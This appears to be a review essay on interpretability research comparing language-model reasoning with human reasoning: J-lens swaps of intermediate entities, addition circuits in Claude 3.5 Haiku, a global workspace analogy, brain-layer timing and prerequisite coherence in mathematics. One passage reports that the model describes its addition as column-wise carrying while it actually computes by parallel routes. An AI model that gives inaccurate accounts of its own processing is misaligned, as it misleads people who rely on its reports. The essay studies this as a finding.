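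To check whether the result depended on the lens, Gurnee and colleagues also built a vector for each intermediate entity without using the lens. They averaged the activations from prompts that imply the same entity through different clues and ask different things about it, then subtracted the average over all entities. They split each vector into a combination of 25 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The combination usually accounted for 10 to 15 percent of the vector's variance. The table covers 90 prompts.

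| What they exchanged | New answer ranked first (%) |
|---|---|
| The J-lens vectors of the two words | 60 |
| The J-lens part of the averaged vectors | 61 |
| The remainder | 28 |
| The remainder, with the J-lens part held at its original values | 6 |

A small part of the averaged vector thus has most of the effect. This is somewhat expected, because the lens selects directions by their influence on the model's words. The last row suggests that the remainder works mainly by changing the J-lens part in later layers. But holding that part fixed also keeps the original entity active, which could by itself push the answer back toward the original one. Averaging also can't separate France from general Frenchness, because all the prompts about France share both.

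A calculation with several steps avoids that problem. Gurnee and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", whose intermediate results are 21 and 42 and whose answer is 49. All three numbers rose in the J-lens ranking during the middle layers. The number 21 reached first place about 71 percent of the way through the network, 42 did so about 8 percentage points later, and 49 came first only in the final layers.

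Patching experiments found that each number affected the answer at about the depth where the lens showed it. According to *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, vectors made from average differences between activations worked in the same bands of layers, so the lens didn't create the order. The bands may be less sharp than they look, because Gurnee and colleagues recorded 25 evenly spaced layers, which makes a gap of 8 percentage points in depth only about two measurements wide.

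### France or Frenchness

Parallel association can explain why replacing France changes the answer, but it makes a different prediction about replacing Paris. Suppose activations have four numbers, for French, Japanese, country and capital city:

| Word | French | Japanese | Country | Capital city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Japan | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
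| Tokyo | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

On the champagne prompt, the French and capital-city components add up to (1, 0, 0, 1), which is Paris. Japan minus France and Tokyo minus Paris are both (−1, 1, 0, 0). For both pairs, the swap formula gives c_s − c_t = 1 and turns the activation into (0, 1, 0, 1), which is Tokyo. If the model works by association, the two swaps should therefore be about equally effective in the same layers.

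If the model composes the steps, which swap works better depends on the layer. Suppose the vectors for France, Japan, Paris and Tokyo are unrelated. Before the model looks up the capital, the activation contains France but neither Paris nor Tokyo, so exchanging Paris for Tokyo does nothing. After the lookup, the activation contains Paris, and replacing France with Japan comes too late to change the answer.

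| Account | Answer after France → Japan | Answer after Paris → Tokyo |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel association | Tokyo | Tokyo |
| Composition, before the lookup | Tokyo | Paris |
| Composition, after the lookup | Paris | Tokyo |

Gurnee and colleagues made this comparison in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the network than swapping the answer. Nanda considers this strong evidence against parallel association, because swapping the intermediate worked much better than swapping the answer in the layers between those two points. The result also counts against the simpler possibility that the vector for France merely resembles the vector for Paris.

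The comparison covers only successful trials, so it can't show how the model answered the 30 percent of prompts on which the swap failed. The median can also hide individual questions that the model answers by association. In addition, the lens may represent some answers badly. Number words were the hardest concepts to swap in Gurnee and colleagues' other experiments, and the answer in the spider example is a number. Swapping answers could therefore fail in the earlier layers because the vectors are poor, even if the answer is already there. Repeating the comparison with averaged vectors for both the intermediate and the answer would test this.

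The results from the open model Qwen 3.6 27B were different. On some of the prompts Nanda examined, swapping the intermediate worked about as well as swapping the answer, as parallel association predicts. Across all the two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate at first seemed to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer worked better at every layer. The replication therefore gives no support for composition in this model.

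Nanda's explanation is that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy, and included pairs such as France and Paris whose vectors are linearly related. The lens is a less likely cause. The replication computed it from 25 prompts instead of a thousand, but Anthropic's tests found that 10 are almost enough. Harder questions with unrelated pairs, such as Tesla's age and radon, would be a better test if Qwen can answer them. The replication also failed to reproduce the arithmetic result, which is the hardest to explain by association.

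An experiment on models that process both images and text is equally inconclusive. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) used 40 multi-step questions about flags, such as which administrative division contains the capital of the country shown. With a Canadian flag, editing only the country-related components changed the answer from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". Editing the capital-related components as well gave better control over the answers. This could mean that the model had already begun to represent the capital by the edited layer, through either composition or association, or just that the first edit was incomplete.

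### What the lens can miss

The basic J-lens can test for Texas and France but not for John Lennon or Stevie Wonder, whose names take several tokens. A fragment of a longer word can also be ambiguous. *Understanding AI from the Inside* gives the example of "photo", which could stand for "photoperiodism" or many other words. Gurnee and colleagues describe extensions for longer names, but their main results concern single-token intermediates. There is therefore little evidence from this method on whether less familiar people, companies and places play the same role.

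Failed swaps are hard to interpret for a related reason. In experiments that applied one swap to several questions, failures were concentrated where the original concept appeared only weakly in the lens, and number words appeared most weakly. The model may compute with small numbers outside the part of the activation that the lens can read, or it may represent them within that part but in directions that don't match the vectors for the number words.

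Deletion experiments show that Sonnet 4.5 depends on the representations that the J-lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues deleted the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, excluding those for words the model was about to say. Deleting them over the widest range of layers reduced accuracy on two-hop questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero, but hardly reduced it on multiple-choice tests and sentiment classification. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, presumably because the written steps replaced intermediate results it would have had to hold internally. But the deleted vectors can include concepts from the question as well as intermediate entities, so the drop in two-hop accuracy doesn't measure how often the model uses an intermediate entity.

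The lens may also detect intermediate entities later than the model identifies them. In the six models that Biran and colleagues studied, the intermediate entity first appeared, on average, between 14 and 34 percent of the way through the network. In Sonnet 4.5, J-lens readouts only become informative at about 38 percent. The models differ, so the depths may not correspond, but if Sonnet 4.5 identifies the intermediate entity as early as the older models do, it completes the first hop before the lens can detect it.

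## What resemblance to human reasoning establishes

On many two-step questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 seems to find an intermediate entity and use it to get the answer. A person asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne might also think of France first. This resemblance alone doesn't establish that the model reasons as people do, because evidence for one kind of likeness may not be evidence for another.

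### Four degrees of resemblance

Two systems can resemble each other by giving the same answers or by having the same intermediate contents, such as France on the way to the answer Paris. They can also run the same algorithm, taking the same steps and combining the results in the same way, or have the same physical implementation, like two calculators of the same make.

Systems with the same implementation run the same algorithm, and systems that run the same algorithm have the same intermediate contents and answers. None of these inferences works in reverse. One student might get from 21 to 42 by adding 21 and 21, and another by remembering a table of doubles. Both have 21 and 42 in mind, but they use different algorithms.

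Whether two algorithms match also depends on the level of detail at which we compare them. When Claude Opus 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it seems to produce the intermediate results 21 and 42, as a person would. At that level the steps are the same, but the model may still add 4 and 17 by a method that isn't taught in school.

### From shared states to shared reasoning

The argument from resemblance usually goes like this:

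1. The model has intermediate states with the same contents as people's.
2. The model uses these states to reach its answers.
3. People use such states for the same task.
4. Therefore, the model and people reason alike.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The model has the states | Probes and lenses, with controls |
| The model uses them | Interventions, such as swapping France for Japan |
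| People use such states | Response times, errors and brain recordings from people |

No experiment on a model can support the premise about people. Many readers accept it because it matches their own experience, but introspection is unreliable. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache note in a commentary discussed below that people often make up explanations of their own mental processes.

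Even if all three premises are true, they establish only that the model and people share some intermediate contents. To conclude that they also share an algorithm, we need another premise, that systems with the same intermediate contents produce and combine them in the same way. The two students with 21 and 42 in mind are a counterexample to that premise.

### Adding 36 and 59

At school, people learn to add 36 and 59 one column at a time. Six plus nine is 15, so they write 5 and carry 1. Then 3 + 5 + 1 is 9, which gives 95.

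Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku solves the same problem. They found two routes that run in parallel:

- One estimates the size of the answer. Features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 lead to a feature for a sum near 92.
- The other finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for a sum ending in 5.

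The only number within five of 92 that ends in 5 is 95. The model doesn't have to carry, because its estimate of the sum already includes the extra ten from 6 + 9.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. They traced the answer in that conversation too and found the same two routes. They propose that the model learns to describe addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while a separate process shapes how it adds.

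| Degree of resemblance | Person using the school method | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 95 | 95 | yes |
| Intermediate contents | last digit 5, carried 1 | last digit 5, sum near 92 | partial |
| Algorithm | one column after the other | two parallel routes, then combined | no |
| Physical implementation | brain cells | arithmetic on computer chips | no |

Only wrong answers could reveal this difference. For example, 31 + 42 is 73 and involves no carrying. If the model estimated the sum as 79, it would answer 83, the nearest number ending in 3, and be wrong by exactly ten. Someone using the school method would rarely make that mistake, because there is no carry to forget. With 36 + 59, which is 95, both methods can produce 85, the school method through a forgotten carry and the model's through a low estimate.

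The model's method of addition differs from the one taught at school, but people use other methods too. They estimate, and, as Lindsey and colleagues point out, many have memorised the sums of one-digit numbers, as the model has. The model also resembles people in giving an inaccurate account of its own method, if Dehaene and Naccache are right about introspection.

An unfamiliar algorithm can still be general. The feature for 6 + 9 is also active in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model must predict the year of publication, 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. The model therefore uses the same component for a calculation that the text never states.

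### The global workspace comparison

An ambitious recent comparison with people concerns how a whole system handles information rather than how it solves one task. According to global workspace theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work in parallel, mostly outside awareness, and information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that all of them can read. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models have developed something that functions like this workspace.

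Their candidate is the J-space, the part of an activation that a small number of J-lens vectors can describe, usually up to 25. They tested it for five properties that researchers associate with conscious access in people:

| Property | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| People can report the content | Replace an item the model has silently chosen, such as soccer | The new item reached the top five answers in 59% of trials with the J-space part of the concept's vector, and in 5% with the rest |
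| People can direct it at will | Tell the model to concentrate on citrus fruit while it copies an unrelated sentence | "Orange" appeared in the J-lens readout |
| It supports step-by-step reasoning | Replace an unspoken intermediate entity | The answer changed to match in most trials |
| Many processes can use it | Make the same replacement across different questions | The answers often changed to match, most reliably for countries |
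| Routine processing doesn't need it | Change the number of characters in a line, as the J-space represents it | The model reported 65 characters instead of 46, but still ended its lines in the same place |

In the test of reports, the effect was concentrated in the J-space part, which made up only 6 to 7 percent of each concept vector's variance. Some of this success follows from how the J-lens selects its vectors, as with the swaps of intermediate entities. The other four properties are more informative because the method builds them in less directly.

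Gurnee and colleagues do not claim that models reproduce the brain's workspace. They found no clearly separate processors in the models. Information in a transformer also moves forward through the layers once per token, whereas global workspace theory describes loops that sustain activity in the brain. Gurnee and colleagues also say it is unclear whether concepts compete for a place in the J-space as the theory requires.

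### Ignition and capacity

In the brain, the theory predicts ignition: as a stimulus gets stronger, it should enter the workspace suddenly and completely, not gradually. Gurnee and colleagues looked for this by blending the initial word vectors of two countries, A and B:

blend = (1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They put the blend into sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and raised α from 0 to 1. At each layer, they measured how far the activation had moved from country B's activation towards country A's. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly with α. From about 38 percent of the way through the network, where J-lens readouts become informative, it stayed close to one country's activation and then switched abruptly to the other's.

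A network can make such a choice without loops or a limited workspace. Suppose a blend starts with odds of 60 to 40 in favour of France, or 1.5, and each layer raises the odds to the power of 1.1. After 25 layers the exponent is 1.1²⁵, about 10.8, and the odds are about 80 to 1. But this process would keep sharpening the choice in later layers, and the measured switch stayed about equally sharp after the 38 percent mark. The experiment is therefore evidence of a change in processing at that depth, but not of the mechanism the theory proposes for the brain.

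The evidence on capacity is also mixed. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, while most estimates put human working memory at three or four items. But several vectors can belong to one idea. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, cite a later analysis that found one or two coherent ideas per layer and about six in total. However, the lens can miss concepts that have no single-token name, which would make the count too low.

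### What the invited reviewers accepted

Anthropic invited three commentaries, which disagree mainly about how much the comparison adds to the experiments. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark in consciousness research. They see close parallels in reportability, selectivity and flexible use, but note that the model lacks dedicated workspace neurons, self-sustaining activity, a body, and lasting memory of its conversations. They think the sequence of layers might partly stand in for the brain's loops, since each layer can build on the results of earlier ones.

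Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness and moral status in AI systems, separate three claims that the word "workspace" can blur:

- Some representations are available for report and flexible reasoning.
- These representations form a unified stream, with shared mechanisms that control what enters it and what it affects.
- The stream is a workspace in the theory's sense, which connects specialised modules and broadcasts to all of them.

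The J-lens results provide strong evidence for available representations but only suggestive evidence for a unified stream. The J-lens could have collected representations that have little in common except a large effect on later words. Each could affect the output through its own mechanism, and the group would still look widely influential.

Neel Nanda is convinced by the evidence that models store intermediate variables in a kind of working memory. But in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, he takes no strong position on whether this memory is analogous to a global workspace, which he considers the least interesting of the Anthropic paper's claims. His position shows that the two questions can be answered separately, since the swaps of intermediate entities would be equally good evidence about Claude even if global workspace theory were wrong about people.

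### Model layers and the timing of brain responses

Brain recordings allow a more direct comparison because they add data about people to data about models. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) compared brain recordings with the layers of GPT-2 and Llama 2. Participants listened to a thirty-minute podcast while electrodes recorded electrical activity directly from their brains, according to AlphaGalileo's *How Your Brain Understands Language May Be More Like AI*. Early brain responses to a word corresponded best to shallow layers, and later responses, in language regions such as Broca's area, corresponded best to deeper layers. The journal published an author correction in April 2026.

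Studies like this usually fit a linear map from each layer's activations to the brain signal at many delays before and after a word begins:

signal at delay t ≈ B(l, t) h(l) + c(l, t)

Here h(l) is the activation at layer l, and B and c are fitted separately for every layer and delay. The researchers then find the delay at which each layer best predicts the signal for words left out of the fitting. If the best delay increases with depth, the order of the layers matches the order of the brain responses.

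Shared word statistics could produce this match even if the brain and the model processed language very differently. Suppose the brain signal depends only on how common a word is and how well it fits the word before it, that these two properties are uncorrelated, and that the rest of the signal is noise.

| | 100 ms | 200 ms | 300 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal variance due to how common the word is | 40% | 30% | 10% |
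| Signal variance due to fit with the previous word | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Predicted by an early layer (captures 100% of commonness, 0% of fit) | **40%** | 30% | 10% |
| Predicted by a middle layer (captures 80% of each) | 40% | **48%** | 40% |
| Predicted by a late layer (captures 20% of commonness, 100% of fit) | 18% | 36% | **42%** |

The best delay rises from 100 to 300 milliseconds with layer depth, although the two systems share only two statistics, both of which could come from a table of word counts. To test whether these statistics explain the trend, researchers can add them to the regression and check whether the layers still predict the signal in the same order. Each layer also adds only a little to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers have similar activations, and a smooth trend across dozens of layers contains fewer independent observations than it seems to.

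The delays are also hard to interpret as processing time. *Mapping Whisper Representations to Human ECoG Responses with Interpretable Time-Resolved Neural Encoding* (2026) compared similar recordings with Whisper, a speech recognition model. At every layer, predictions of the brain signal began to improve shortly before a word started. This could reflect anticipation, or just that neighbouring words are related. Early layers matched responses around the start of the word, and middle layers matched later ones. The experiment did not isolate specific levels of language, so the paper treats this pattern only as a difference between layers.

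Other work matches model layers to the location of brain activity instead of its timing. In *How does longer temporal context enhance multimodal narrative video processing* (2026), early visual and auditory regions corresponded best to the lower layers of a model that processes video, sound and text, and several language regions corresponded best to its deepest layers. Several comparisons thus show a rough order from sensory detail to context. This order supports the idea that people and models share some intermediate contents, but many algorithms could produce it.

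A model's activations can predict brain activity better than a list of grammatical labels just by containing more information, including information about grammar. Structural probes recover much of a sentence's grammatical tree from activations. Goldstein and colleagues' findings, which AlphaGalileo presents as a challenge to rule-based theories of language, are therefore compatible with the brain using grammatical rules. *Linguistics and Human Brain* (2026), a review of the field, leaves open whether models compute hierarchically as brains do or reach similar behaviour through statistical learning.

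### Why broad categories come first

Neural networks can also resemble humans in how they learn. Children tend to learn broad distinctions, such as animals versus plants, before finer ones, such as birds versus fish. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2019) shows that very simple networks do the same and explains why.

Suppose a network learns the properties of birds, fish, flowers and trees. All four grow, birds and fish move, and flowers and trees have roots. Only birds fly, only fish swim, only flowers have petals and only trees have bark. The distinction between animals and plants involves more of these properties than the distinction between birds and fish, so it is a stronger pattern in the data. The strength of a pattern, s, is a singular value of the table of things and properties. It is √3, or about 1.73, for animals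 versus plants and 1 for birds versus fish.

Now take a network that has two layers of weights and no other operations. Let a be the strength with which it has learned a pattern so far. If the weights start small and equal, and all four things are equally common, gradual error correction gives, in suitable units of time,

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

With a single layer of weights, the equation is da/dt = s − a. The table shows how long each network takes to learn half of each pattern, starting from a = 0.001.

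| Pattern | Strength s | Time with two layers | Time with one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Animals versus plants | 1.73 | 2.2 | 0.7 |
| Birds versus fish | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |
| Flowers versus trees | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7 |

In the two-layer network, the output depends on the product of two weights, and each weight grows in proportion to the other. Learning is therefore slow at first for every pattern, and it speeds up sooner for strong ones. A one-layer network lacks this feedback, so all the patterns reach the halfway point together.

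The data, the learning rule and the two layers are enough to produce the order. A network that learns in the same order as a child may therefore have nothing else in common with the child. Children may still learn in this order for a similar reason, and Saxe and colleagues offer their mathematics as a theory of children's learning too.

Transformers show a related pattern. *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of Neural Language Models* (2026) trained them on artificial languages with four categories of words. Early in training, the models treated the higher-level categories as uniform. The result held for six orderings of the categories, with ten models trained on each. The pattern describes changes during training, not differences between layers.

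### Hard questions right, easier ones wrong

If models built up knowledge as people do, a model that can solve a hard problem should usually solve the easier ones it builds on. Cui, Do and Sachan (2026), in *Do LLMs Exhibit Coherent Knowledge Structures in Mathematical Reasoning?*, tested this with 4,118 school mathematics questions and the records of 18,066 students. They had GPT-4.1-mini label each question with concepts from New York State's mathematics standards, which also specify each concept's prerequisites. One question counted as a prerequisite of another only if every concept in the first was a prerequisite of some concept in the second.

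For each question that a learner answered correctly, they calculated the share of its prerequisites that the learner also answered correctly. They tested eight models, all of which wrote out their reasoning. These are three of them:

| Learner | Questions correct (%) | Prerequisites correct, for questions answered correctly (%) | Correct answers with every prerequisite correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
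| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.6 | 79.0 | 20.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 84.0 | 84.9 | 31.1 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 92.5 | 93.9 | 48.2 |
| Students | 79.6 | 93.6 | 72.7 |

Cui and colleagues emphasise the last column, where the best model scored 48.2 percent and the students 72.7. Scores in that column depend heavily on the number of prerequisites, which averages 16.4 per question. A learner who had a 0.796 probability of getting each question right, independently of the others, would have a 63 percent chance of getting two prerequisites right but less than a 3 percent chance of getting 16 right. Students who had attempted only some of the questions would have had fewer prerequisites to satisfy than the models, which answered every question. In a subset with manually checked labels and 7.7 prerequisites per question, both scores were higher, at 55.7 percent for the best model and 81.6 percent for the students.

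The middle column is a fairer comparison because it doesn't require a correct answer to every prerequisite. The students did 14 percentage points better on the prerequisites of questions they had answered correctly than on questions in general. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was only 0.9 points. A correct answer to a hard question was good evidence that a student could answer the easier ones, but almost no evidence that Claude could. Qwen3-Next could not have shown a difference above 7.5 points, since it answered 92.5 percent of all questions correctly.

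Some of the models' mistakes on easy questions may have other causes. The models answered an English translation, so a bad translation could make a model fail a question that was easy for the students, who had read the original. The automatic concept labels were right for only 317 of the 400 questions that the researchers checked, although the main result held in the checked subset.

In another experiment, Cui and colleagues gave the models three solved examples before each question. Examples of prerequisites changed the accuracy of three Qwen models by between −0.56 and +0.70 percentage points, and examples of the same skill or with similar content helped more. They conclude that models rely on matching patterns in the context rather than on a hierarchy of prerequisites. But the experiment didn't include students, so it can't show that people would have benefited more from the prerequisite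 examples.

Cui and colleagues also argue that the dependencies belong to mathematics itself, so any reliable reasoner should respect them. This is true of some dependencies, but others depend on the method used. Students learn carrying as a prerequisite for two-digit addition, for example, but Claude 3.5 Haiku adds through parallel routes without carrying. Different questions could be easy for a model with different algorithms, so its results could violate the human order even if it were not just matching patterns. Either way, the study is evidence against a close resemblance in how models and students acquire or apply mathematical knowledge.

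### Predictions, reliability and consciousness

Resemblance is most useful as a source of predictions. Dehaene and Naccache proposed adapting a test in which people must avoid an obvious response, a task thought to require conscious control. Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage that implied France through croissants and the Louvre, and asked it to name either the country or a different one. Deleting the J-lens vector for France in the earlier layers of the J-space's range hardly affected naming, but made the model fail to avoid "France" about five times as often. The experiment came from a theory of human consciousness, and researchers might not otherwise have tried it. Its result is evidence about the model whether or not the theory is correct.

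A model whose reasoning resembles a person's isn't necessarily reliable. It can go through the right intermediate steps and still make mistakes in them, and a model can be reliable while using steps that no person would. The prerequisite study also suggests that examiners can't safely assume a model that answers hard questions can answer easier ones, although this assumption works with students. Developers who need a model to perform a task correctly have to test it on that task.

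Whether a model understands what it computes depends on what we mean by understanding. If understanding means using one representation to answer many different questions, the country-swap experiments are evidence for it, and the poor results with number words show its limits. If understanding also requires knowing how one reached an answer, Claude 3.5 Haiku doesn't meet that standard on addition, but neither would people on the many tasks where they wrongly explain how they reached theirs.

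What the resemblance implies about consciousness depends on a theory that experiments on models can't settle. Philosophers distinguish access consciousness, which is the availability of information for reasoning and report, from phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience. Gurnee and colleagues present evidence of something like the first but take no position on the second. Dehaene and Naccache, who defend global workspace theory, hold that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, so a full functional match would leave no further question about consciousness. Butlin and colleagues call the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that this kind of research has produced, but remain highly uncertain about subjective experience. One reason is that scientists developed global workspace theory by comparing conscious and unconscious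 states in people. This comparison can miss conditions present in both states, such as having a living body, which language models lack and which may be necessary for experience.
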